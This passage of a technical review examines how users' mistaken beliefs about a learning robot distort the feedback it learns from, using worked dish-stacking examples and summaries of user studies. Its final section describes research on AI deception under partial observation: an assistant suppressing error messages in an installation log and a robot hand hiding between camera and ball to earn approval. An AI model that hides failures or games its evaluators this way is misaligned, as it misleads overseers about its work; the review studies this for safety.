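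According to Habibian and colleagues, participants were unsure whether the informative robot had learned any of the three preferences, though it had learned two. They recognised that the combined robot had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup. The published averages support this for the shelf, where ratings rose from 4.50 with the informative robot to 6.05 with the combined one, and for the position, where they rose from 4.15 to 6.60. For the cup, the appendix gives an increase from 4.45 to 6.75, which would mean that participants wrongly believed the combined robot had learned it. These figures are probably a copying error, because they are identical to those for a separate question about how interpretable the robot was, and the article's text and main chart describe the opposite result. The correct averages are therefore missing for the preference that mattered most. The statistical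 tests on these ratings also have 38 degrees of freedom, more than ten participants can justify.

In the stacking task, participants could stop after any query and declare the robot ready to work on its own, up to a limit of 12. By the researchers' measure of regret, the robot was typically ready after two to four queries. Participants answered all 12 of the informative robot's queries and never became confident in it. With the combined robot, they stopped after about six. The estimate of when the robot was ready is less certain than the count of queries, because regret depends on a participant's true preferences, which the researchers had said in their first study they could not observe.

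This is the clearest evidence in the work that people's beliefs about a learner affect what they do. Users who couldn't tell what the robot knew gave it about twice as many answers. But the users who stopped sooner may not have needed elaborate inference to do so. The combined robot's later queries resemble its learned behaviour, so these users may simply have watched it do the task properly a few times. A robot that asked informative questions and occasionally performed the whole task might have had the same effect, but neither study included one.

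### From beliefs to answers

None of these tests shows that a mistaken idea of what the learner knows changes the user's answers. The simulations could not show this, because the simulated users inferred the robot's belief as a level-3 user does but then answered literally, according to their own reward function. Changing how many queries they remembered therefore changed their picture of the robot but not how well it learned. The people in the two in-person studies may have answered differently because of what they thought the robot knew, but the researchers measured their ratings and when they stopped, not this effect. To detect it, an experiment would have to show the same query to people with the same preferences but different beliefs about the robot.

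The findings show how a user can form a mistaken model of the learner without anyone giving them false information. Participants who taught the informative robot misjudged what it had learned. Teacher-model drift can therefore occur even when the learner chooses its own queries, although Mirenzi and Admoni call such learners immune to it.

Later work has extended the approach, though no one seems to have independently replicated the surveys or the robot studies. *Communication-Driven Robot Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a dissertation that includes the question-asking model, also covers robots that communicate through touch and augmented reality. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) calls communication *implicit* when it arises naturally from the user's involvement in the learning, and *explicit* when the robot deliberately signals a summary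 of what it has learned. In the review's case study, explicit communication improved reported learning, trust and intuitiveness, but the review still describes communicating a robot's learning to its teacher as an unsolved problem.

Participants' comments in the in-person studies hint that answers may be affected too. Some were unsure which part of a query to consider. They didn't know which trajectory to choose when one stacked the dishes but carried them at the wrong height and the other got the height right but didn't stack them. The researchers had expected people to choose the trajectory that got right whatever mattered more to them, as the response model assumes. They now suspect that a query can vary several features when it is meant to show what the robot has learned, but should vary only one when the robot needs an answer. The explanations that Merker and colleagues added to their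 queries address the same confusion. Because their response model then counts only the features that the explanation names, a pair that differs only in features the robot has settled has no information gain.

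## How a mistaken assumption about the learner distorts answers

If a mistaken model of the learner changes people's answers, it can do far more damage than the occasional slips that the response model allows for. To calculate the damage in the dish robot example, suppose hypothesis 1 is true, so the user gives stacking a weight of 3 and low carrying a weight of 1. The robot again offers option A (stacked but carried high) and option B (carried low but unstacked).

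It helps to follow the odds between the two hypotheses on a logarithmic scale. Each answer of A adds 2 to the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of hypothesis 1, and each answer of B subtracts 2. The unit on this scale is the *nat*, equal to about 1.44 bits. If $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the probabilities that the user really gives each answer, the average movement toward hypothesis 1 is

$$2\,\bigl[P(A) - P(B)\bigr].$$

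A literal user answers A 88% of the time, so each answer moves the robot's belief an average of 2 × (0.88 − 0.12) = 1.52 nats toward the truth.

### Leaving out what seems settled

Suppose the user believes that the robot has already learned to stack and only needs to know how high to carry the dishes. The user ignores stacking and judges the two options on height alone. Judged this way, option A has a reward of 0 and option B a reward of 1, so the user chooses B with probability 0.73. This would be helpful if the user were right about the robot and the robot understood that the answer concerned only height. But the robot treats the answer as a judgment on both features, so each answer moves it an average of 2 × (0.27 − 0.73) = −0.92 nats, toward the false hypothesis.

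Asking more questions makes this worse. After ten such answers, the robot favours the false hypothesis about 90% of the time and the true one about 3%, with ties in the rest. After ten literal answers, it would favour the true hypothesis more than 99% of the time.

The robot cannot detect the mistaken assumption from its own confidence. Under the earlier stopping rule, which penalizes each question by 0.1 bits, the robot stops asking when it is 98% sure of one hypothesis. It is right 98% of the time if the user answers literally, but if the user leaves out stacking, it becomes just as confident after an average of 3.3 answers and is wrong 88% of the time. When it is wrong and the stack is too tall to carry low, the robot leaves the dishes unstacked, and the user gets a reward of 1 instead of 3.

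Leaving out a feature changes the user's answers only when the options differ in that feature. If both trajectories stack the dishes and only the height varies, the user chooses the low one 73% of the time whether or not they think about stacking. The risk therefore lies in pairs that vary something the user considers settled. Even with such pairs, the robot still moves toward the truth on average, though more slowly, as long as fewer than about 62% of answers ignore stacking and the rest are literal.

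### Insisting on what the learner seems to have missed

A user can also underestimate the robot. Suppose the user thinks the robot has learned nothing about stacking, and so answers A every time to emphasize it. The robot quickly and correctly rules out hypothesis 2. But these answers cause a problem if the robot is also considering a hypothesis under which only stacking matters, with weights of 4 for stacking and 0 for low carrying.

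This stacking-only hypothesis gives answer A a probability of 0.98, compared with 0.88 under the truth. Each A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the false hypothesis by 0.98/0.88, or about 1.11. After ten answers the odds are

$$\left(\frac{0.982}{0.881}\right)^{10} \approx 3,$$

so if the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the robot now gives the false one a probability of 75%. It has learned that stacking matters more but is losing sight of the fact that low carrying matters too.

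The robot needs the occasional answer of B to find out how much low carrying matters. A single B would multiply the odds in favour of the truth by 6.6, enough to cancel about 17 answers of A. A user who never answers B, for fear of confusing the robot, withholds the evidence for their weaker preference.

This mistake is slower and easier to correct than leaving out stacking. Answers to the original pair depend only on the difference between the two weights, so weights of 6 and 2 would predict the same answers as weights of 4 and 0. The robot could tell these apart by asking about two trajectories that both stack the dishes, only one of which carries them low. Someone anxious to teach stacking has no reason to distort that answer, and about ten literal answers would typically cancel the error. The new pair would also provide slightly more information at the start (0.04 bits against 0.03),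 so a learner that chose its queries by information gain would choose it over the original, which could limit the harm.

### Why random error is less dangerous

Random errors push the robot in both directions. Suppose the user tosses a coin to answer the original query a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time and answers literally otherwise. The average movement toward the truth is then $1.52\,(1-\varepsilon)$ nats, which is positive unless every answer is a coin toss. If half the answers are coin tosses, the robot needs about twice as many answers to learn the same amount.

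Noise still does some harm. A robot that considered a continuous range of weights would see the user choose A 69% of the time instead of 88%, and would estimate that stacking outweighs low carrying by 0.8 points instead of 2. But it would still identify which feature matters more, and it could correct the size of the gap by allowing for a constant rate of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did.

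One might hope to protect the robot from biased answers in the same way, by lowering the rationality coefficient so that each answer counts for less. If the coefficient is $\beta$, an answer moves the log odds by $2\beta$ instead of 2, and the average movement becomes

$$2\beta\,\bigl[P(A) - P(B)\bigr].$$

The coefficient changes the size of this number but never its sign.

| Rationality coefficient in the robot's model | Literal user (nats per answer) | User who leaves out stacking (nats per answer) |
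|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.52 | −0.92 |
| 0.5 | +0.76 | −0.46 |
| 0.1 | +0.15 | −0.09 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A lower coefficient delays the wrong conclusion, but when the user is literal, it delays the right one by the same factor. If the user always answers A, a lower coefficient can strengthen the evidence for the wrong conclusion. With a coefficient of 0.5, ten answers of A favour the stacking-only hypothesis by about 6 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. This is because the robot now assigns a higher probability to someone with the true weights choosing B, so ten answers without a B are stronger evidence against those weights.

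Estimating the coefficient from the answers doesn't help either. The user who leaves out stacking chooses B 73% of the time, and so does a literal user with the weights of hypothesis 2 and a coefficient of 0.5. If the robot fits both the weights and the coefficient, this false description will match the answers perfectly, and the robot will model the user as a slightly inconsistent person who cares most about low carrying.

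The robot can correct the bias only if its response model represents the cause. If the robot knew that the user was ignoring stacking, it would expect answer B 73% of the time under hypothesis 1 and 95% of the time under hypothesis 2. The occasional A would then be strong evidence for hypothesis 1, and the robot would move 0.27 nats toward the truth per answer. That is less than a fifth of what it learns from literal answers, because the user's answers leave out the most useful information.

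### What survey respondents leave out

These calculations show what would happen if people answered this way, not that they do. The best-known evidence that people leave out what a questioner already knows comes from survey research. Suppose a survey asks how satisfied you are with your marriage, and then how satisfied you are with your life. You could include your marriage in the second answer, or assume the interviewer already knows about it and wants to hear about everything else.

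Schwarz, Strack and Mai (1990), in *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences*, proposed that the effect of a specific question on a later general one depends on whether the two seem to belong together. If they seem unrelated, the answer to the specific question tends to carry over into the general one. If they seem to be part of the same conversation, respondents follow the ordinary rule against repeating themselves and leave out what they have already said. The general answer may then shift in the opposite direction from the specific one. After several specific questions in a row, however, the general question sounds like a request for a summary, so respondents include what they have already said. Schwarz and colleagues report an experiment that supports this account.

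Like the answer from the user who skips stacking, this answer is sincere and misleads only someone who takes it to cover more than it does. A robot might produce the same effect by asking about stacking and then offering a choice between options A and B. But after several narrow questions, the user might treat the next pair as a summary and weigh both features again.

The survey and robot cases differ greatly, though. Survey respondents rate one thing on a scale, whereas the robot's user chooses between two visible options and would have to ignore an obvious difference between them. Respondents who leave something out are also usually right that the interviewer already knows it, because they have just said it, while the dish robot's user is wrong about what the robot knows. The size of the survey effect is also uncertain. Other research on life satisfaction ratings has often found that earlier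 questions make only a small difference, and results are inconsistent across studies.

### People who steer an optimizer

Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) tested strategic answers more directly in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*. They asked 21 people to help an algorithm find the highest point on a curve. The algorithm chose a position along the horizontal axis and queried the curve's height there. Participants could see the whole curve and answered by sliding a cursor up or down and clicking.

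The algorithm is Bayesian optimization, a standard method that keeps an estimate of the curve and a band of uncertainty around it. It tends to ask about places where the estimate is high or very uncertain. Honest answers near a small peak can therefore keep it there for several questions. A participant who understood this could give a false height to send it elsewhere. In one illustration, an exaggerated answer changes the estimate enough that the algorithm explores the far side of the graph.

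Each participant completed ten rounds of ten questions and then twenty rounds of five. The researchers compared the highest point found from participants' answers with the highest point the same algorithm found when given the true heights. Participants did better overall (p < 0.001), and their advantage grew as a round went on (p = 0.031). On a scale from 0 for a truthful answer to 100 for the largest possible distortion, the average answer scored 19.7. The standard deviation was 26, so a minority of large distortions probably accounts for much of that average. Some of the rest could be careless clicking, since the experiment had no comparison group of people trying to answer accurately.

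The interface asked participants for the height of the line, which makes their departures from the truth more striking. Colella and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people told simply to supply data still tried to guide the system's future predictions. But their own participants had an explicit shared goal, and 18 of the 21 had a background in computing, technology or engineering. Participants who knew about Bayesian optimization did not score significantly higher overall, though they may have improved faster within a round (p = 0.042).

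Steering helped here because participants had an accurate model of the learner. After every answer, the screen showed them the algorithm's current estimate and its uncertainty. In a small pilot without this display, people were much less able to steer. The experiment supports the claim that people will give false answers to guide a learner, but it did not test what happens when they misjudge what the learner knows. The task also differs quite a bit from a preference query, because participants reported a number they could read off a graph and could distort it by any amount, whereas someone comparing two trajectories can only choose one of them.

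### People who adapt to a recommender

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, used a music player to vary what people believed about an algorithm without changing how it chose songs. They reasoned that a literal listener reacts only to the song. If listeners behave differently depending on what they believe about the algorithm, or about whether it will affect what they hear later, they are not simply reporting their taste.

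The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour. Everyone listened to two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song. The player chose the songs at random, so nothing listeners did could change the music in those sessions.

The experiment varied two of the participants' beliefs independently. The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they also told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and gave a third no explanation.

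Listeners who believed that likes and dislikes mattered most used those buttons 1.9 times as often as listeners who believed that listening time mattered most. Expecting recommendations also changed listeners' behaviour on almost every measure. Random assignment made the groups comparable and the songs came from the same pool, so these results are strong evidence that people's beliefs about an algorithm affect the feedback they give it.

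The study is weaker evidence that users give false feedback, because a listener who presses "like" more often may be pressing it for songs they do like but would not normally bother to rate. Pairwise queries don't allow this kind of adaptation, since every query gets one answer. The groups also differed in their beliefs about the update rule, meaning which actions the algorithm would count, and not in their beliefs about what it had already learned about their taste. The dish user is mistaken about what the learner has already learned.

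The listeners' motive is also somewhat uncertain. If they were adapting to get better recommendations, the description of the algorithm should have had a larger effect on those who expected to receive recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no significant interaction of this kind. They suggest that people who game their recommendations in everyday life may do so out of habit, and argue that a wish to please the experimenter can't explain the results. Both are plausible, but the study might also have been too small to detect the interaction.

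The closest match to a misleading answer comes from the questionnaire at the end, where nearly half the participants described trying to influence the algorithms they use. Some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it. Others kept separate accounts for different moods or browsed privately. A literal learner would misread this behavior, counting an ignored song as evidence of dislike. But the true share may be lower, because the question prompted such stories by asking whether people ever "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it and by giving two examples.

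The experiments suggest that assuming users answer literally is a convenient simplification, since people sometimes adjust their answers to suit a learner. None of the experiments shows that people do this when choosing between two trajectories, or measures how often they do it because of a false belief about what the learner knows.

### What happens when the learner expects a teacher

If users may be answering strategically, a learner could interpret their answers that way. Milli and Dragan compared the risks of doing this when the user is answering literally with the risks of taking answers literally when the user is trying to teach.

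Their example of the grass and the pavement shows the difference. Suppose walking on the grass is allowed, the robot starts with even odds that it is, and a literal person takes the pavement, as happens half the time. A robot that expects literal behaviour lowers its probability that grass is allowed to one third, which is the wrong direction but leaves room for correction. A robot that expects teaching concludes with certainty that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on it if it were allowed.

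The reverse mismatch, in which the person is teaching but the robot expects literal behaviour, is milder because the robot learns too little from the demonstration but does not draw a false conclusion. If grass is allowed, the person walks on it, and the robot correctly infers this. If grass is forbidden, the person takes the pavement, and the robot gives a probability of only two thirds to the right answer when it could have been certain.

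Milli and Dragan prove that this pattern holds in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff $U$. Write $H$ for the human and $R$ for the robot, with subscripts $L$ for literal and $T$ for teaching (they call it pedagogic). Then

$$U(H_T, R_T) \;\ge\; U(H_T, R_L) \;\ge\; U(H_L, R_L) \;\ge\; U(H_L, R_T).$$

The proof takes three steps. $R_T$ is by definition the best response to a teaching human, so it does at least as well with one as the literal robot $R_L$ does. A teaching human, by definition, does at least as well with $R_L$ as a literal human does. $R_L$ is the best response to a literal human, so it does at least as well with one as $R_T$ does. Therefore, a robot that interprets a teacher literally never does worse than a robot that interprets a literal human as a teacher.

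They then tested the robots on demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people in an earlier experiment. Participants moved through a grid towards a goal, across tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or lose them points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others also earned points for the moves of a second person, who would watch the demonstration and then cross a different grid.

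As the proof predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with literal participants than the literal robot did with teaching ones. More surprisingly, the literal robot did slightly better even with participants who were trying to teach, though that difference was not significant. This is probably because the participants did not teach quite as the model assumed. The teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In a simulated population with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the problem, since 90% would still have been better than the literal robot's score, so the participants must have departed from the model in other ways too.

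A more realistic model did not help either. A blend of literal and teaching behaviour predicted people's moves far better than either alone, but a robot that used it was no more accurate. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at revealing the goal behind it. They prove this with a small example in which the more predictive of two models gives the true goals a combined probability of 0.125, against 0.148 for the other. (The published formula for the second figure contains an extra factor of two thirds.) However, the example depends on the robot wrongly treating two goals as equally likely when one is twice as common in the data, an error for which the less predictive model happens to compensate. With the right starting belief, the more predictive model would also reach 0.148.

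### A learner that allows for both

Peltola and colleagues were more optimistic. Their learner chooses its own yes-or-no questions, which is closer to active preference learning, and it can benefit when a user plans answers to influence the next question. Suppose the user prefers one of two unrelated options. A user who plans perfectly says yes to the better option and no to the worse one, even if the worse one is quite good. A learner that accounts for this can identify the better option from a single answer.

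The same inference can mislead the learner when the user is literal. A literal user who likes the worse option 60% of the time will say yes to it 60% of the time, and each yes would lead the learner to conclude that the worse option is better. In 100 simulated searches for a target word among 100 words, a learner that assumed the user was planning did much worse with a literal user than an ordinary learner did. When the simulated user did plan, the same learner performed best.

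Their safeguard is a response model that mixes the two:

$$P(q \mid w) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{literal}}(q \mid w) + \alpha\,P_{\text{planning}}(q \mid w).$$

The learner starts without assuming a value for $\alpha$, the weight on planning, and estimates both $\alpha$ and the user's goal from the answers. In the simulations, it performed about as well as a learner given the right model from the start, whether the user was literal or planning.

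The researchers also tested the mixture with ten students and researchers, each of whom helped the system find 20 target words by answering whether a given word was relevant to the target. The learner with the mixture found relevant words faster than one that took every answer literally, and the difference was significant after 12 questions (p < 0.01). This is the best evidence that people's answers to a learner's questions contain information that a literal reading misses. The study was small, though, and participants were told to help the system as quickly as possible, which encourages planning. It also compared only two learners, so it does not show how strategic the participants were.

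The findings are compatible with Milli and Dragan's warning. Both studies found that a learner that simply assumes strategic behaviour does badly with literal people. They differ on whether a blended model fixes this, perhaps because people have fewer ways to depart from the model when answering yes or no than when choosing a whole path across a grid.

But neither deals with a user who is wrong about what the learner knows. The planning user in the word search predicts the learner's next move correctly, and the proof about literal robots assumes that a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person would. The user who leaves out stacking breaks this assumption. The table shows what happens to the dish robot if it reads that user literally, or if it reads every user as someone who ignores stacking. Positive numbers are movements toward the true hypothesis.

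| How the user answers | How the robot reads the answer | Hypothesis 1 true (nats per answer) | Hypothesis 2 true (nats per answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literally | Literally | +1.52 | +1.52 |
| Literally | As ignoring stacking | +1.50 | +0.03 |
| Ignoring stacking | Literally | −0.92 | +1.81 |
| Ignoring stacking | As ignoring stacking | +0.27 | +0.17 |

With enough answers, the robot reaches the right conclusion in every row except the one where it takes the mistaken user's answers literally, so a literal reading is not always safer. But the alternative works only because the robot has correctly guessed which feature the user thinks is settled. If hypothesis 1 were true and the robot guessed that the user was ignoring height when they were actually ignoring stacking, each answer would move it 1.20 nats toward the false hypothesis, which is worse than the literal reading.

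A mixture could include users with various mistaken beliefs, but each added type of user gives the learner another way to explain the same answers. Until studies with people show which mistakes are common, reading answers literally is a reasonable default for pairwise queries, particularly if the learner avoids pairs that differ in a feature the user may consider settled.

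## How beliefs about the learner's abilities and surroundings enter preferences

People usually prefer one behaviour to another because of what they expect it to lead to, such as unbroken plates or a safe arrival. If they are mistaken about the robot's abilities or the world, even a sincere answer can be misleading.

### What the robot can go on to do

Dandekar and colleagues propose that users judge a clip partly by what they think the learner will be able to do after training. In their example of the car and the cliff road, suppose arriving by the cliff road is worth 4 points to the user, arriving by the long, safe road is worth 2, and a crash is worth −16. The user watches one clip of each road, and the car drives perfectly in both. If the user expects the trained car to drive that well every time, the cliff road is 2 points better, and under the usual response model they choose it 88%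 of the time. If they expect a crash on one trip in five, the cliff road is worth 0 on average, and they choose it 12% of the time. The preference flips when the expected crash rate passes 10%, although the clips and the user's values stay the same.

The usual response model adds up the reward in each clip and ignores what might happen afterwards. A later alternative, the regret model, judges each action by how it compares with the best the learner could do, which assumes that the learner will behave perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues replace this perfect behaviour with whatever the user imagines. If $\pi_b$ is the policy, or way of behaving, that the user expects from the trained learner, the value of action $a$ in state $s$ is its *advantage*,

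$$A^{\pi_b}(s,a) = Q^{\pi_b}(s,a) - V^{\pi_b}(s).$$

Here $Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ is the total reward the user expects if the learner takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi_b$, and $V^{\pi_b}(s)$ is what they expect if it follows $\pi_b$ from the start. The user then chooses between two clips by the usual logistic formula, but with this score in place of each clip's reward:

$$S = \sum_{t} \gamma^t A^{\pi_b}(s_t, a_t).$$

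The sum runs over the steps of the clip, and $\gamma$ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers recruited 259 people online. After using attention checks and randomly removing some people to balance the groups, they analysed data from 46 people in each of three groups. The first group watched a video of a simulated car that obeyed the rules and overtook safely. The second watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed one faster drive and one more cautious drive, both legal.

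People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was modest. If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had seen the crashes would be the more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

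The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, and the videos could have changed which answers those were. A more basic problem is that a video of crashes may make people care more about safety and also lower their opinion of the car. Written comments showed that the crash group thought worse of the car's driving, but the experiment can't show how much of the shift in answers came from that opinion.

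### Which beliefs would produce the best robot

The idea that users should hold accurate beliefs about the robot is ambiguous, because the robot in the clips is still learning and the users' answers will change it. For a fixed set of pairs, Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as any belief that would lead a user to give the answers that produce the best trained robot. In practice, this means judging each clip by the best behaviour that training could achieve.

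If the robot can learn any behaviour and receives unlimited correct answers, the user should imagine perfect behaviour, as the regret model assumes. If the robot's motors are unreliable, or its network is too small to represent the best policy, the user should imagine worse behaviour.

Ordinary users are unlikely to hold this belief, because it is a forecast of how training will turn out. The researchers note that forming it may require knowledge nobody has. They think people are more likely to go by the robot's current behaviour, their experience of similar machines, or a guess at how good such a machine can get. Someone who goes by current behaviour would be too pessimistic early in training, when the robot is clumsy. A polished demonstration could make them too optimistic.

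The ideal is also specific to one robot. A user who expects a car to crash will teach it to avoid the cliff road, which is good advice if the car is likely to crash. But if the developers reuse those answers to train a car that drives better, the new car may learn to take the longer road unnecessarily.

Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from a mistaken forecast. Suppose the user misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$. If $J^*$ is the expected total reward of the best robot that training could produce, and $J^\delta$ is that of the robot trained on the mistaken answers, then

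$$J^\delta \ge J^* - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The mistake matters only if it is large enough to make the wrong action look best. In that case, the robot loses at most $\delta$ each time it reaches that state, and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ allows for reaching it at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a one-point misjudgment could lose the robot up to 100 points. The theorem covers clips of a single step, a user who makes no errors in answering, and a robot that obeys every stated preference. The researchers extend it to several mistakes by using the largest one, though two mistakes in the same state can add up if the user overrates one action and underrates the other.

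A simulation gives some idea of how much users' mistaken beliefs about a learner can reduce its return. A robot crossed a grid of 49 squares towards a goal worth 200 points, past two cliff squares that each deducted 200. It moved at random a fixed share of the time, and simulated users compared its paths assuming that this share was 0%, 10%, 30% or 50%. The table shows the average return after training.

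| Random moves the user assumed | Robot with 0% | Robot with 10% | Robot with 30% | Robot with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result for three of the four robots. For the robot that moved at random 10% of the time, users who assumed it was perfect did better than users who knew the truth. For the least reliable robot, assuming 10% random movement was worse than assuming none, even though 10% was closer to the truth. Underestimating a perfect robot lowered the result by more than four points, whereas assuming that the least reliable robot was perfect lowered it by only about one. The results support the idea that users' beliefs about ability matter, but a smaller error in those beliefs did not always produce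 a better robot.

### How the world works

A bad driver and a slippery surface affect a user's choice between two roads in the same way, because each makes a crash more likely. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, treat beliefs about both as beliefs about *dynamics*, the probabilities of what happens after each action. In one of their examples, a robot fetching coffee in the rain can carry an umbrella, which makes it more likely to spill the coffee, or go without one and get wet.

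Suppose the user scores a spill as −10 and a wet robot as −2. If they think carrying the umbrella raises the risk of a spill by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 1, so they prefer the robot to carry it. With an increase of 40 percentage points, the expected loss is 4, and they prefer the robot to get wet. A learner that interprets this second preference using the true figure of 10 will infer that the user hardly minds a wet robot.

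Gong and Zhang's method estimates the user's reward function and the user's beliefs about dynamics at the same time. It uses ratings of single trajectories instead of comparisons. The method assumes that users work out how they would expect the robot to behave, given what they want and how they think the robot works, and then rate a trajectory by how closely it matches. For a trajectory with $n$ steps, the predicted rating is

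$$\hat g = g_{\max} \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} \hat\pi(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/n},$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the top rating and $\hat\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the robot's action under the policy the user expects. The learner then searches for weights and beliefs that together predict the ratings it has received.

The researchers gave simulated users badly mistaken beliefs, such as that the "up" command moved the robot down. The full method's error in the learned rewards was 12.2. A version that assumed the user understood the robot correctly had an error of 26.7 and learned nearly the reverse of what the user wanted. The test favoured the full method because the simulated users produced their ratings much as the method assumes.

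They also ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 12 valid responses each for a humanoid coffee robot and a wheeled one. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely than the wheeled robot to spill coffee while holding an umbrella, but participants expected the opposite. On a five-point scale, they rated the humanoid's risk of spilling at 3.58, compared with 2.92 for the wheeled robot (p = 0.047). They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 versus 2.83, p = 0.027).

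The full method correctly inferred from the ratings that participants expected more spills from the humanoid and cared more about keeping it dry. The version that assumed participants' beliefs were correct inferred the opposite preference. This is encouraging, but the study tested only the direction of these two inferences, with very small groups. It does not show that the method can recover how much an individual cares about either outcome.

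Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, provide much stronger evidence that beliefs about the world change people's feedback. In their randomised experiment, 211 people, nearly all from Arizona State University, helped plan routes for Elfie, an elf crossing a grid with holes in it to fetch a cookie. One set of instructions described the ground as stable, and the other described it as slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal was the same for everyone, and participants never saw Elfie move, so they could not find out which description was right.

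In one task, participants chose between a direct route along the edges of holes and a detour that added at most about ten steps. To generate the routes, the researchers used a scoring system that deducted 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. On stable ground, the direct route is better. On slippery ground, each square next to a hole had a one-in-three chance of a slip into the hole. Crossing just one of these squares loses about 33 points on average, so the detour is much better.

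Participants also rated how likely Elfie was to slip, which let the researchers estimate how much of the instructions' effect on feedback came from changing this belief. They analysed people who saw pictures of grass and people who saw ice separately. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the slippery instructions moved feedback towards the safer routes.

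| Scenery | Effect through rated risk (95% interval) | Remaining effect of the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.59 (0.29 to 0.92) | 0.48 |
| Ice | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.55) | 0.66 |

The total effect is large, about one standard deviation in both cases. Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, it is also good evidence of cause and effect. The split between the columns is less certain, since the researchers could not assign people's ratings at random. Some of the remaining effect may come from beliefs that a single five-point question did not measure, and some from people doing what they thought the instructions called for, given that one set began with "Relax" and the other with "BE CAREFUL!"

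Participants also gave feedback by dragging parts of a planned route and by placing obstacles in Elfie's way. The researchers found no significant difference between these methods and comparisons, so changing the kind of feedback may not solve the problem.

Shaheen and colleagues did not train a learner on these answers, so we can only infer that one would mistake the user's belief for a preference. That inference is safe for any learner that assumes its users understand the ground. If the ground is stable and the user keeps choosing detours, such a learner has to conclude that the user likes long routes or dislikes hole edges. Watching the robot might correct the user's belief, but the researchers point out that a cautious user may never let the robot near an edge.

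### Behaviour the user does not see

Users may also have to guess what the learner did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies users who see only part of a trajectory. In one example, an AI assistant tries to install two pieces of software and the user reads the log. If the second installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message in the log or suppress it.

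Suppose a user values an openly reported failure at −1, skipping the second installation at 0 and a hidden failure at −4. They must choose between a log that shows an error and one that doesn't mention the second program. If they think there is a 10% chance that the second log hides a failure, it is worth −0.4 on average, so they prefer it. If they think the chance is 50%, it is worth −2, so they prefer the log with the error.

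In the mathematical version, the user sees observations $o$ and gives probability $B(s \mid o)$ to each sequence of events $s$ that might have produced them. If $G(s)$ is the total reward of that sequence, the user compares the averages

$$\sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

for the two options. A standard learner assumes that the user saw everything. If observations depend on events without any randomness, then even with unlimited answers it learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks.

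Lang and colleagues prove that when this leads the learner away from the best policies, it must make users overestimate it more, as the assistant does by hiding errors, or reduce their underestimation of it in a way that leaves them worse off, or both. As an example of the second problem, a successful installation may leave nothing in the log. If the user takes this to mean that the assistant skipped the job, the assistant will learn to print a long report that the user would prefer not to read. The first problem arises when users trust the assistant too much, and the second when they are too suspicious of it. Both would disappear if the user knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about probabilities, which the researchers call unrealistic.

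The theorem describes what training rewards, not how often real systems behave this way. Lang and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wen and colleagues in which trained language models misled people who had limited time to check their answers. *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that study's experimental setup and its relevance to standard training. The post describes its counter-evidence as not comprehensive.

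In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré propose that the learner should interpret an answer as a response to what the user thinks happened. They start from an incident in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes stopped between the camera and the ball, and people who thought it had succeeded gave it positive feedback. These people would presumably prefer this clip to one in which the hand touches the ball but fails to close, while someone who knew that the first hand was empty would probably prefer the second clip.

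A learner that knows about the misunderstanding can take the positive feedback as evidence that the user wants the ball grasped. Write $\lambda(\xi)$ for the features a trajectory really has, $\epsilon(o)$ for the features the user thinks it has, and $R$ for the value of each feature. The real value of the behaviour and the user's score are then

$$G(\xi) = \lambda(\xi) \cdot R, \qquad G_O(o) = \epsilon(o) \cdot R.$$

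If the learner knows $\epsilon$ as well as the scores, it can try to solve for $R$.

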